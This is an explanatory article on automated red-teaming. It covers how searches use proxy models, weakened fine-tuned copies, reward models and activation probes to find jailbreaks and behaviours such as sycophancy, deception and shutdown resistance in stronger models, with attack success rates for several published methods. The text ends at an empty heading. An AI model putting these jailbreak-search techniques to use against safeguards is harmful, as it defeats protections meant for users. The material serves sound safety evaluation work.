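# Using a cheaper model to estimate a stronger model's reward in automated red-teaming and evaluation search

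## How the search works and why a cheaper model scores it

Red-teaming a language model means searching for inputs that make it misbehave, so that its developer can find faults before the public does. In automated red-teaming, other language models do most of this work by writing test prompts, reading the answers and deciding what to try next. Evaluation search uses the same method to look for a wider range of behaviour, such as flattery, deception or resistance to shutdown, and its inputs may be whole simulated workplaces with emails and software tools.

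Such a search can take thousands of attempts, and each attempt needs several samples because a language model gives different answers to the same prompt. This quickly gets expensive on the strongest models. Researchers therefore often run the search on a cheaper model, or estimate the scores with a small statistical predictor, and try only the best finds on the stronger model they want to evaluate. This approach is useful only if the estimated scores predict the stronger model's scores well.

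### One turn of the loop

Suppose researchers are looking for cases where a model flatters a user's bad plan. This is a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or praise a user against the evidence. The search starts with a *proposer*, a language model that writes and revises test inputs (some papers call it the attacker, the auditor or the investigator). Its first *candidate* is a message from a user who is about to put all their savings into an umbrella shop in a desert town and wants an opinion. The *final model*, the strong and expensive model being studied, replies that the town gets nine days of rain a year. A *judge*, usually another language model with a written rubric, reads both messages and gives the reply 0.1 on a scale from 0 for a candid answer to 1 for unreserved praise.

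The search now keeps, revises or drops the candidate. Here the proposer reads the reply and the score and revises: the user has now worked on the plan for two years. The new reply admires the dedication and leaves the rain to a closing remark. The judge gives it 0.4, so the revised version becomes the starting point for the next round. A further revision moves the shop to a rainy city. The reply is all praise, but the plan has become a sensible one, and a competent judge gives 0. (This is why the judge has to see the candidate as well as the response.)

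Searches differ mostly in what they do with the scores. An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates and makes variants of the highest scorers. Reinforcement learning changes the proposer's weights so it writes high-scoring candidates more often. In a search over long conversations, each candidate is one branch of a conversation, and the proposer can extend the branch or go back a few turns and try a different message.

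### The final score

Write x for a candidate, y for a response and J(x, y) for the judge's score. The candidate's *final score* is

R(x) = E[J(x, y)], where y is a random response of the final model to x.

The reward R(x) is the average score the judge would give over infinitely many responses to x. In practice, researchers estimate it by averaging the scores of n responses. If the judge answers only yes or no, R(x) is the probability that the final model misbehaves on x, and the standard error of the estimate is the square root of R(1 − R)/n. For a candidate that works half the time, the standard error is 0.22 with five samples and 0.11 with twenty, so five samples are enough to rank candidates roughly but too few to measure any one of them well.

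The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the judge finds the behaviour. *AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a whole red-teaming system as the judge's expected verdict over a benchmark of tasks. The paper also sets the responding model's temperature (the setting that controls randomness) to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next token and gives a reproducible answer. One sample per candidate is then enough, but the search mostly misses behaviour that would otherwise show up in, say, one response out of ten.

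An unfinished conversation needs a score that looks ahead. Jao and Lampinen (2026), in *Value Probes*, treat an audit as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. The state s is the conversation so far, the action is the proposer's next message, the model's reply completes the next state s′, and the reward r(s) is the judge's score at that point. The value of a state is

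V(s) = r(s) + γE[V(s′)], with γ = 0.9.

A branch that scores 0 now and for the next two turns, then ends with a score of 1, has a present value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. A search guided by V keeps this branch, while one based only on the current turn's score would drop it.

### From single questions to whole audits

The automated loop goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), by Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind. One language model, the proposer, wrote questions, a 280-billion-parameter chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive replies. Half a million questions, written with no feedback from the chatbot, drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time (18,444 failures). The team then trained the proposer by reinforcement learning, with the expected harmfulness of the reply as its reward. At the most aggressive setting, the rate passed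 40%, but the proposer mostly repeated one approach that worked, and 78% of its questions contained the same word.

The classifier in that experiment had 1.4 billion parameters, one two-hundredth of the chatbot's size, so the search used a cheaper model from the start. Perez and colleagues advised that if the classifier raises many false alarms, its output should be treated only as a list of possible failures for people or other classifiers to check. They worried more about false negatives, since nobody sees a failure that the classifier misses.

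People were still doing much of this work by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes 38,961 attacks on models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Size made no difference for most types of model, including plain language models and models merely instructed to be harmless. But models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer, became harder to red-team as they grew, and this matters for everything that follows.

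In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that runs the loop over whole conversations. The researcher supplies a *seed*, a short description of a situation to test. The proposer uses the seed to invent a user, write the system prompt, simulate any tools the scenario needs and talk to the model under test. If the model resists, the proposer can roll the conversation back and try another approach. A judge scores the transcript at the end. The first public run covered 14 models and 111 seeds.

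Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software. The standard set has grown to more than 170 seeds of up to 30 turns each, with 38 scoring dimensions. A full run takes a few hours and requires "a non-trivial API spend", according to Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*.

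### What the cheaper model replaces

The *proxy score* is whatever cheap estimate of R(x) steers the search. There are three places to save money in computing it.

The most direct way to save money is to have a *proxy model*, smaller or older than the final model, reply to the umbrella-shop message. The same judge scores the reply. The proxy score is again an average of J(x, y), but y now comes from the proxy model. The assumption is that messages that draw flattery from the proxy model tend to draw it from the final model too.

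A researcher can also collect responses from the final model and use a cheaper judge to score them, as Perez and colleagues did with their small classifier. Only the scores are then in doubt, and a better judge can rescore the stored responses later. Errors from using a proxy model's responses are harder to fix, because rescoring them doesn't show how the final model would have responded.

A learned predictor can also estimate the score without a judge, and in the extreme case without a response. Jao and Lampinen built a predictor that averages the final model's activations (the numbers passing through the network) at one layer, over the latest exchange, and applies a single linear formula to estimate V. The final model still has to reply, since its activations are the input, but no judge has to score the reply. Their search keeps four branches alive, tries two new messages on each and runs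 for twelve turns, which makes 96 responses. A judge that scores every response three times adds 288 calls per audit, and the predictor removes all of them. On three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, audits steered by the predictor reached peak scores that differed from those of judge-steered audits by no more than 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Reasons for replacing it

The obvious reason to use a cheaper model is price, which adds up over the many calls a search makes. One pass through Petri's standard set can require over 5,000 responses from the model under test, and a search needs many such passes to improve its candidates rather than just test them. Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, looked for ways one AI agent can get private information out of another, with settings that imply 400 simulated conversations per scenario. They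 argue that testing one candidate in a multi-turn simulation takes too much computing and time for methods that depend on sampling candidates in bulk or training a specialised attacker. They ran their agents on a mid-sized model by default, partly because this made it easy to compare larger and smaller ones afterwards.

Access, as well as price, can be a reason to use a stand-in model. Many commercial models return only text. Some search methods need the model's log-probabilities, which show how likely each possible next token was. These can reveal that a candidate has moved the model towards a behaviour even when no sampled response shows it yet. Yuan and colleagues wanted to build on an earlier method that needs log-probabilities from the responding model. They used the judge's confidence in its own verdict instead, and hosted the responding models themselves for stable access. Jao and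 Lampinen's predictor needs activations, so it works on models with downloadable weights, or inside a laboratory that is auditing its own model. A team outside the laboratory that wants log-probabilities or activations for a closed model has to get them from a stand-in.

The reason most particular to safety work is *sparse reward*. A search relies on differences between scores, and a well-behaved final model produces hardly any. In Anthropic's first Petri run, every model on the published chart had a mean sycophancy score below about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 0.007. Suppose a typical candidate makes the final model misbehave once in 1,000 responses. With five samples per candidate, about 199 candidates out of 200 will show no misbehavior, and the proposer cannot distinguish near misses from hopeless candidates. If the proxy model misbehaves once in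 ten responses, the same five samples will show at least one failure for about 41% of candidates, which gives the search score differences to work with.

Jao and Lampinen needed training data for their predictor, but a well-aligned model produces few positive examples. So they audited a weaker model, kept its transcripts and scores, and passed the transcripts through the stronger model only to record its activations. Zhang and Yang describe the same difficulty in their search, where many proposed strategies gave no observable signal because they exposed no weakness.

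It is less clear how far sparse reward forces researchers to use a proxy. Zhang and Yang searched directly against GPT-4.1, the most privacy-conscious of the three models they compared in this role. No attack succeeded in the first steps, but the search had found serious weaknesses by the end. Their proposer read full transcripts of failed attempts, which can show how an attack failed, while the score is just zero. So the problem is probably worst for methods that learn from the score alone. A weaker model gives plenty of signal, but some of it applies only to that model. Yuan and colleagues, reviewing earlier work on reinforcement learning for red-teaming, note that attackers trained against weaker models tend to overfit to them and do poorly against more robust ones.

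### What the substitution saves

Suppose a search scores 5,000 candidates with five samples each, and a sample costs $0.20 on the final model and $0.01 on the proxy model. The researchers then choose the 100 best candidates and do a *confirmation run*, in which they draw twenty fresh samples per candidate from the final model.

| Step | Samples | Price per sample | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search on the final model | 25,000 | $0.20 | $5,000 |
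| Search on the proxy model | 25,000 | $0.01 | $250 |
| Confirmation run on the final model | 2,000 | $0.20 | $400 |

The proxy route costs $650 in total. The direct route costs $5,400, including $400 for a confirmation run. It needs that run because if all 5,000 candidates had a true failure rate of 20%, about 34 would still fail in at least four of five samples by chance, and the search would select those. A proxy model at a twentieth of the price makes the whole process only about eight times cheaper because the confirmation run is still full price and accounts for $400 of the $650.

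The table leaves out the costs of the proposer and the judge. Using the proxy instead of the final model to generate responses saves N × n × (f − p), where N is the number of candidates, n is the number of samples per candidate, and f and p are the prices per sample of the final and proxy models. The saving here is $4,750 whatever the other roles cost, but it is a smaller share of the total when they are expensive. With a judge that costs $0.20 per response, the search costs $10,000 on the final model and $5,250 on the proxy, a saving of just under half.

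### When to leave the final model in place

By the same arithmetic, the substitution doesn't save money in small searches. Scoring a candidate on the proxy saves $0.95, but a sensible team will want to check first that the proxy's scores are meaningful. If that check costs another $400 in final-model samples, the substitution breaks even only at about 420 candidates. Somebody with fifty handwritten scenarios is better off running them on the final model for $50, which makes checking the proxy unnecessary.

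It also makes little sense to use a cheaper responding model when most of the money is spent on other models. According to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, the proposer typically uses the most tokens in Petri because it sees the full conversation and reasons about its next step at every turn. A cheaper responder doesn't reduce that cost. If the judge is the main cost, it makes more sense to replace the judge, though Meridian Labs recommends the strongest one available because weaker judges' scores can be noisy enough to hide real differences between models. A judge that ranks every branch at every turn, as in Jao and Lampinen's comparison, is a much better target for savings than Petri's, which reads each transcript once, at the end.

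Meridian Labs also tells users to choose the model under test by the research question, "not cost". This is clearly right for the results a team finally reports, because a score from the proxy model measures the proxy's behavior rather than the stronger model's. But it leaves open which model should answer during the thousands of intermediate steps that only produce a shortlist.

Some tasks are too hard for the cheaper model. For example, a search might target scenarios in which an AI agent quietly weakens the security of a large software project while appearing to improve it. A small model that cannot navigate the project will score near zero in all of them because it lacks the skill, so its scores don't indicate what a capable model would do in the same scenarios.

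Scoring may also matter less than the structure of the search. Jao and Lampinen compared their method with ordinary Petri audits that had the same token budget. Keeping several branches and choosing at random which to continue raised the mean peak score by 0.24 on the smallest model and by 0.15 on the two larger ones. Choosing with the predictor instead added another 0.06 to 0.10. This extra gain was consistent, but a team with limited time might reasonably widen its search before improving its proxy score.

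### Falling prices

All these prices are changing. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Their article summarises Roodman's longer study, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), which tracks five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The price of a level of performance drops 66% a quarter when that level is new and 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye warn against reading the figures as exact, because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market, and a long audit conversation differs considerably from a multiple-choice exam.

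Waiting for prices to fall is enough for some questions, such as how models of a certain capability behave in general. A search that costs $5,000 today on a newly reached level of performance would cost about $1,700 after one quarter at the early rate. But most audits concern a particular model that people are about to use. Next year's cheaper model with the same benchmark score may misbehave in quite different ways, so searching its responses is no substitute for auditing the current model.

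The trend does improve the proxy. With prices falling 13-fold a year, a model that costs a twentieth as much as the final model can do roughly what cost the full price 14 months earlier, and the lag is shorter for recently reached levels of performance. As the proxy becomes capable of more tasks, the case for using it gets stronger. The price gap is unlikely to close, though. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competition brings the price down. The weeks around a release are also when an audit is most useful.

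## Choosing what stands in for the stronger model

A stand-in should misbehave often enough to give the search some signal and should rank candidates roughly as the final model would, but these requirements conflict. A model with no safety training complies with nearly every request, so its scores barely distinguish the candidates. A close copy of the final model should rank candidates well, but it misbehaves just as rarely and is probably just as expensive. The options also differ in the access they require, which often settles the choice before other factors matter.

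### Smaller relatives and other developers' models

The simplest choice is a smaller model from the same family, which needs no special access if the developer offers several sizes. Using one assumes that the developer trained all the sizes on similar data and with similar safety methods, so that they share weaknesses.

In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave the same machine-written prompts to a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. The average attack success rate on Meta's Llama 3.1 was 21.1% at 8 billion parameters and 19.8% at 70 billion. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, it was 29.9% at 7 billion and 28.8% at 72 billion, and the other two pairs differed by half a point. These similar rates are encouraging for using a smaller model as a stand-in, though two models can fail equally often on quite different prompts. A smaller model that fails about as rarely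 as the larger one saves money, but it doesn't help with sparse reward because the search gets no more failures to learn from.

Prompts that work on one model may transfer poorly to larger models in the same family. In *FERRET*, Pala, Toh and colleagues (2025) collected prompts that worked on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and tried them on other models. The prompts succeeded 35% of the time on the 13-billion version and 29% on the 70-billion version, but 55% on the newer Llama 3 70B and 49% on GPT-4o, which comes from a different company. Llama 2's developers had trained it unusually hard to refuse, and this seems to have mattered more than whether the models were related. Measured similarity between two models may therefore be a better guide to choosing a stand-in than a shared family name.

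An open model from another developer is the usual choice when the final model is closed. The tester can run it on rented hardware without rate limits and can read its log-probabilities and activations. Using its reward to estimate the final model's requires a stronger assumption that the two models behave alike, because they may share neither training data nor safety methods.

Hu and colleagues searched for prompts that broke one open model, then tried them on others. Prompts found on Llama 3 8B worked on four Mistral and Qwen models 81% to 87% of the time. Prompts found on two Mistral models and a Qwen 2.5 model worked on Llama 3 8B only 61% to 63% of the time, while those found on a Qwen 3 model worked on it 89% of the time. In the study's other tests, Qwen 3 models were nearly as hard to break as Llama 3.1, while Mistral and Qwen 2.5 were easier. This is only a pattern across a few models,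 but it suggests choosing a proxy about as robust as the final model, even though a robust proxy produces few failures.

### Mixing several models

A tester who isn't sure which proxy to trust can use more than one. The proxy score is then a weighted sum,

S(x) = w₁R₁(x) + w₂R₂(x) + …,

where R₁(x) is the candidate's average judge score on the first proxy model and the weights add up to 1. The hope is that a candidate that works on several models exploits something they have in common, which the final model may share. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has also used a weighted mix of models.

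Hu and colleagues gave equal weight to two proxies, Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Llama 3 8B with extra safety training. For each of 200 harmful behaviours in HarmBench, a public test set, a proposer wrote 1,000 prompts. Each proxy responded five times to each prompt, and a classifier marked each response as harmful or not. A prompt's score was its number of harmful responses, from 0 to 10. The proxies generated two million responses in total, but only the top 30 prompts per behaviour, at most 6,000 overall, went to the more expensive final model.

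At least one of the 30 prompts worked for 99.5% of the behaviours on GPT-4o and 96% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures are weak evidence of how well the proxy scores ranked the candidates. If each prompt had an independent 10% chance of working, at least one of the 30 would work about 96% of the time, so the Claude result could come from a shortlist in which 90% of the prompts fail. Such a shortlist may still be good enough for finding the model's failures.

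The same method did much worse on GPT-5, succeeding on 14% of behaviours at the minimal reasoning setting and 23% at the low setting. At the medium setting it never succeeded, and most requests returned an error message instead of a response. Hu and colleagues suspect that a separate filter blocked these requests. No downloadable proxy includes the filters a company puts around its own model, so anyone testing the deployed product has to account for them separately.

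Hu and colleagues do not report comparing the pair with either proxy alone, so it is unclear what the mix added. Using two proxies also doubles the cost of the search responses. Summing their scores can hide disagreement. A prompt that scores 5 on one model and 0 on the other gets the same total as one that scores 3 and 2, though the second seems more likely to work on a third model.

### A weakened copy of the final model

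Another way to get more failures is to train a copy of the final model to be less cautious. The copy keeps most of the original's knowledge and habits but misbehaves more often. *AUTO-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses such a copy in a reinforcement-learning search for rewording strategies that should each work across many different requests. Successes are even rarer in this kind of search than in a search for one working prompt.

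Each attempt goes as follows:

1. A small language model writes a strategy, and a second small model uses it to reword a harmful request from HarmBench.
2. Automatic checks test whether the strategy repeats earlier ones and whether the reworded request still asks for the same thing. If either check fails, the attempt ends with a penalty and the larger models never see it.
3. Otherwise the weakened copy and the final model both respond. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, marks each response 0 if it is safe and 1 if it is harmful.
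4. The reward is the sum of the two marks.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first small model so that it writes high-reward strategies more often.

When the copy's response was safe, the final model's response was usually safe too. Liu and colleagues therefore set the reward to 0 if the copy's response is safe, 1 if only the copy's response is unsafe and 2 if both responses are unsafe. Suppose 30 of 100 strategies work on the copy, and one of those also works on the final model. A search using only the final model would get 99 zeros and one success. With the copy, it would get 70 zeros, 29 ones and one 2, so it can learn from partial successes before it has a full one. A tester could also save money by querying the final model only when the copy's response is unsafe.

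The drawback is that the extra reward can change which strategy looks best. Reinforcement-learning theory describes a class of bonus rewards that provably leave the best policy unchanged, but this bonus is not in that class. For example, a strategy that always works on the copy and never on the final model has an average reward of 1. A strategy that works on the copy 45% of the time and on the final model 40% of the time averages at most 0.85. The search would therefore prefer the first strategy, even though it is useless against the final model.

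How far the copy is weakened therefore matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues trained a series of copies on increasing amounts of harmful data and used a measure called the *First Inverse Rate* to pick one. They send the same prompt to every model in the series, from the original to the weakest copy. If weakening works as intended, the responses are safe up to some point and harmful from there on. An *inversion* occurs when a model gives a harmful response but a weaker copy gives a safe one. For example, if the second of four copies is the only model in the series to respond harmfully, it is the "first inverse" for that prompt. A copy's First Inverse Rate is the share of prompts for which it is the first inverse.

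Liu and colleagues choose the last copy before the rate jumps. They argue that the jump marks the point where the harmful data starts to scramble the model's behaviour in general, so its failures are less informative about where the original is weak. They tested six copies of each of six models. The search did best with the copy this rule picked, even though copies weakened further failed more often.

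The main test covered 16 open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues measured success on requests held back from training, averaged over the 100 best strategies from each search. Averaging their results over the 16 models gives:

| Search method | Mean attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.8% |
| With early stopping of bad attempts | 24.7% |
| With the weakened copy's score | 29.2% |
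| With both | 38.4% |

The two additions together raise the rate by more than the sum of their separate effects. *Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), in the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports an improvement of "up to 16.63%". That figure matches the average gain in percentage points in the 2025 results. The largest gain for a single model was 42 points, on the smallest Gemma 2. All these rates are somewhat inflated because the 100 strategies are the ones that did best on the same requests used to measure the rates.

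The weakened copy helped most where the ordinary search had found almost nothing, as one would expect if sparse reward was the problem. On its own, it raised the rate from 0.5% to 8.2% on Llama 2 7B and from 6.2% to 25.3% on the smallest Gemma 2. It made almost no difference on the larger Gemma 2, where ordinary reinforcement learning already reached 45%. R2D2, a model trained specifically to resist attacks, was an exception. The full method reached 12% on it, while sampling strategies from a prompt with a few examples reached 27%. The copy's score also made the strategies more alike on 11 of the 16 models, apparently because the search settled on whatever worked against the copy. Adding the early checks mostly undid this.

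Making a weakened copy normally requires the final model's weights, or a fine-tuning service that accepts harmful training data. For cases where neither is available, Liu and colleagues weakened the model through its prompt instead. They simulated this case with two open models of about 70 billion parameters. On both, success rose from about 5% with ordinary reinforcement learning to just under 15%. A weakened copy helps with sparse reward, but it is as large as the original and costs about as much to run.

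### Ranking several revisions at once

A search can also get more from the final model's responses by scoring them better. Pala and colleagues' method, Ferret, does this for Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search from 2024. Rainbow Teaming keeps its candidates in a grid so that the search doesn't fill up with variants of a single success. One axis is the type of harm, the other is the style of attack, and each cell holds the most effective prompt found so far. At every step, a language model rewrites a prompt from one cell to suit another, and a judge decides whether the new version replaces the prompt already there.

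Ferret writes five revisions of a parent prompt per step instead of one. It drops those too similar to the parent, gets the final model's response to the rest, and uses Llama Guard 2 to discard any that fall under the wrong type of harm. A scoring function then picks the best remaining prompt, which enters the grid if it is better than the prompt already in its cell. Ferret makes more attempts at cells with weak prompts.

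Pala and colleagues compared four scoring functions. The simplest is Llama Guard 2's estimated probability that a response is unsafe. In the second, the language model Mistral 7B compares responses in pairs and picks the more harmful one. The third uses Mistral to remove revisions that are worse than the current occupant and Llama Guard 2 to choose among the rest. The last is a *reward model*, a version of Llama 3 8B trained on 24,000 ranked pairs from earlier searches to give a harmfulness score. Llama Guard 2 and GPT-4 then graded the finished grids, with these attack success rates:

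| Method | Llama 2 7B, graded by Llama Guard 2 | Llama 2 7B, graded by GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B, graded by Llama Guard 2 | Llama 3 8B, graded by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 49% | 92% | 60% | 90% |
| Rainbow Teaming with category filter | 89% | 81% | 92% | 80% |
| Ferret, Llama Guard 2 score | 100% | 78% | 100% | 76% |
| Ferret, Mistral judge | 97% | 75% | 99% | 89% |
| Ferret, Mistral and Llama Guard 2 | 94% | 91% | 95% | 80% |
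| Ferret, reward model | 95% | 95% | 94% | 89% |

When Llama Guard 2 both guided the search and graded the results, the measured success rate was 100%, compared with 78% and 76% under GPT-4's grading. This is a mild case of a search exploiting its judge. The reward model's results held up best across the two graders, and Pala and colleagues recommend it as the scorer.

Ferret's headline result, 95% success against Rainbow Teaming's 49%, was measured with Llama Guard 2, which counts a success only if the response falls under the type of harm assigned to that cell. GPT-4's measure counts any unsafe response, and on it plain Rainbow Teaming scored 92% and 90%, about the same as Ferret with the reward model. So most of the improvement comes from putting prompts in the right cells. Ferret was not finding twice as many failures, but the improvement is useful if the aim is to cover many types of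 harm.

The speed gains are smaller and depend on the success rate at which the search stops. Pala and colleagues compared Ferret with Rainbow Teaming plus the category filter, a stronger baseline than the original. Ferret reached 75% success in 112 minutes instead of 202 (45% less time) and 90% in 299 minutes instead of 352 (15% less). With GPT-4 as the grader, the time reduction fell from 58% at the lowest success threshold to about 5% at the highest. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, Ferret reached 85% in 234 minutes instead of 418.

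A smaller reward model is cheaper to run but lowers the search's peak success rate, which was 84% with a model of half a billion parameters, about 90% with models of 2 to 3 billion and 95% with the 8-billion one. Writing more revisions per step also had diminishing returns, since searches with three, four and five all ended near 94%.

Ferret's scorers rate candidates after the final model has responded to them, so each step can require five responses from that model. Ferret finds good candidates in fewer steps but doesn't reduce the cost of each response. If the final model's responses are the main expense, candidates have to be ranked before the final model responds.

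### Ranking before the final model responds

*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes a search that ranks candidate prompts before testing them, because the pool is much larger than the number the tester can send. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives both a predicted score and a margin of error, estimates how each untested prompt would do. The search sends the most promising prompt, adds the result to its data and predicts again. It also penalises overlap with earlier successes, which it can compute exactly because comparing texts doesn't need a response from the model.

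*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a far larger space. Its proposer works from instructions that combine a harmful request with one or more tactics from a public collection. Using two tactics per instruction gives over 8 trillion combinations, and an earlier method, WildTeaming, picks among them at random.

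Zymet and colleagues draw 500 random combinations per trial and rank them with a very small neural network of a few thousand weights. Its input is a short list of numbers representing the meaning of each text. For each combination, the network outputs an expected score μ and a variance σ², which is large where the network has had little similar training data. The search then draws a random score from the normal distribution N(μ, σ²) for each combination and picks the combination with the highest draw. A combination can win because its expected score is high or because its variance is high, so the search keeps exploring. Only the winner goes to the proposer and then to the final model. The judge's verdict is used to update the network, and a successful combination is removed from the pool so that the search can't score by repeating it.

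Over 10,000 trials on Llama 3 70B, random choice succeeded 8.8% of the time, a version tuned for exploration 15.5%, and a version tuned to exploit what it had learned 45%. Random choice needed about eleven final-model responses per success, while the version tuned to exploit needed just over two. On Llama 3.3 70B, that version raised the success rate from 18.3% to 55.8%.

This needs only text access, and the ranking takes almost no compute. But the network has to learn from the final model's own failures. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, running 10,000 random trials would produce about ten failures, which is very little to learn from. Zymet and colleagues' hardest case was almost a hundred times easier than this.

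### A predictor trained on earlier audits

Audits of an older or weaker model can supply the missing failures. Jao and Lampinen's predictor, the *Value Probe*, can learn from these audits. It estimates the value V of an unfinished conversation, which is the judge's future scores with a discount factor of 0.9 per turn.

Training starts with a set of finished audits. Each one is a tree, because the proposer tried several continuations at some points, and the judge has scored every exchange in it. Jao and Lampinen work backwards from the ends of the branches. At the last exchange, the value is just the judge's score. Before that, they use one of two rules:

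V_mean(s) = r(s) + 0.9 × the average value of the continuations tried from s

V_max(s) = r(s) + 0.9 × the highest value among those continuations

Both rules give an opening exchange credit for misbehaviour that comes later. For example, an opening exchange might score 0 and have two continuations. One ends with a score of 0.1. The other scores 0.2 and leads to a final exchange that scores 0.8, so with a discount factor of 0.9 its value is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.92. The first rule averages the two continuations' values, which makes the opening exchange worth 0.9 × 0.51, or about 0.46. The second uses the higher value, which makes it worth 0.9 × 0.92, or about 0.83.

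Jao and Lampinen then treat each exchange's averaged activations as a vector h and fit a weight vector w by least squares so that w · h approximates V. They fit a separate w for each behaviour and leave the model under audit unchanged.

The audit runs a 12-turn *beam search* with b = 4 live branches. At each turn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposes k = 2 new messages for each branch, and the probe picks the four candidates to keep. Afterwards, a judge scores every exchange, and the highest score is the audit's result.

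Jao and Lampinen ran the same search with two other ways of choosing the survivors. The first chose them at random. In the second, Claude Opus 4.8 read each branch and forecast how strongly the audited model would show the behaviour in the coming turns. They took the median of three forecasts per branch, which accounts for the 288 extra calls per audit. They tested 18 behaviours, with ten audits for each combination of behaviour, model and method.

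The transfer test used audits of Gemma 3 4B, the smallest of the three Gemma 3 models, to train probes for larger models. None of the larger models' own replies entered the training data. The mean peak scores, with the V_max version of the probe, were:

| How the search chose branches | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 forecasts | 0.81 | 0.76 | not tested |
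| Probe trained on the model's own audits | 0.80 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Probe trained on Gemma 3 4B audits | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

On the 12B and 27B models, the borrowed audits worked as well as the models' own, with an average difference of about 0.01 or less for either version of the probe. On the 27B model, the expensive judge was not clearly better than random choice. Its advantage was 0.04, with a margin of error of 0.07.

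Gemma 4 31B is the most realistic case, because it belongs to a newer generation than the model that supplied the data. The probe beat random choice by 0.11 on average and on 15 of the 18 behaviours. Jao and Lampinen conclude that a tester can use such a probe on a new model with no measurable loss in performance compared with a probe trained on that model's own audits. They did not run this comparison for Gemma 4, so the claim of no measurable loss rests on the two Gemma 3 models.

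It is a little surprising that the transfer works, because the probe learns where conversations with the 4B model tend to lead, and the search uses it to predict where conversations with a 31B model will lead. It should work when a build-up of pressure or flattery affects both models in the same way, but less well for behaviour only the stronger model is capable of, since the weaker model's audits contain no examples of it.

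These tests used only Gemma models, and nobody has shown that audits of one family can train a probe for another. The search still needs the final model's activations and responses, so it doesn't help anyone who can't afford those responses. The peak score is the highest from many exchanges, so it partly reflects luck, and a confirmation run is necessary here too.

A predictor can also learn the wrong thing. In earlier experiments with simpler probes, Jao and Lampinen built training pairs of good and bad conversations in four different ways. The two kinds of probe that did best on their own type of data did worst on the others. One had apparently learned to detect another model's writing style, and the other to track the length of the response. Mixing the four types of data helped. Anyone training a predictor on old audits should at least test it on scenarios it hasn't seen, and preferably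 on audits from a different setup.

### Matching the option to the tester

The failure rates in this table are for the final model's responses to typical candidates. They are rough judgements based on the cases these studies covered, few of which involved a model that fails less than once in 100 attempts.

| Option | Access to the final model | Budget | Final model's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
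| Smaller model of the same family | Text | Small; the relative's price plus a confirmation run | Several percent or more, unless the relative is clearly less cautious |
| Open model from another developer | Text | Small; suits very large searches | Any, if the proxy is about as robust and still fails sometimes |
| Weighted mix of models | Text | Small to medium; each added model adds its full cost | Any; most useful when no single proxy is an obvious match |
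| Weakened copy | Weights or fine-tuning; text may do if a prompt can weaken the model | Large; the copy costs about as much to run as the original | Below about 10%, where ordinary search stalls |
| Scorer that ranks responses, as in Ferret | Text | Large; the final model responds to every candidate that reaches it | Several percent or more |
| Predictor that ranks candidates before a response | Text | Medium; thousands of final-model responses to learn from | Roughly 5% or more |
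| Value Probe trained on earlier audits | Activations | Medium to large; saves judge calls but no responses | Low, if a weaker relative has already supplied failures |

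## Checking before the search that the proxy predicts the final score

A proxy can seem suitable and still rank candidates badly, which makes the search waste compute on the wrong ones. A pilot can catch this before optimisation starts. The tester scores 100 to 200 varied candidates on both models and compares the two sets of scores.

### Running the pilot

At the prices used earlier, sampling 200 candidates ten times each costs $400 on the final model and $20 on the proxy. Most of the candidates can come from the proposer's first round, because the search will start from candidates like these. Handwritten candidates can fill in any behaviour that round doesn't cover. The judge, system prompt and temperature should be the same as in the search.

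A pilot of 200 candidates is enough to tell a useful proxy from a useless one, but not to choose between two similar proxies. If the observed correlation between the proxy and the final score is 0.50, the 95% interval is about 0.07 to 0.77 with 20 candidates, 0.34 to 0.63 with 100 and 0.39 to 0.60 with 200. A pilot with only a handful of points is nearly useless. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional* (2026) compares models by their attack success rates in five categories of harm, and with five points even a correlation of 0.9 has an interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.99.

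The pilot needs repeated samples, as the search does. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models 20 times each, at several temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests drew a mixture of refusals, partial answers and full compliance. On Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1, a single response matched the verdict from repeated sampling 90% of the time, but the model refused most of the requests every time. The requests it sometimes complied with were the least stable, and those are the ones a search is mainly meant to find.

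Someone should also read a sample of the responses, because a mistake the judge makes on both models counts as agreement between them. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) used an open safety classifier to label the responses of 150 small models to adversarial prompts. The models failed to refuse 53% of the time according to the classifier, but an audit of its labels lowered the estimate to 28%.

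### What each statistic measures

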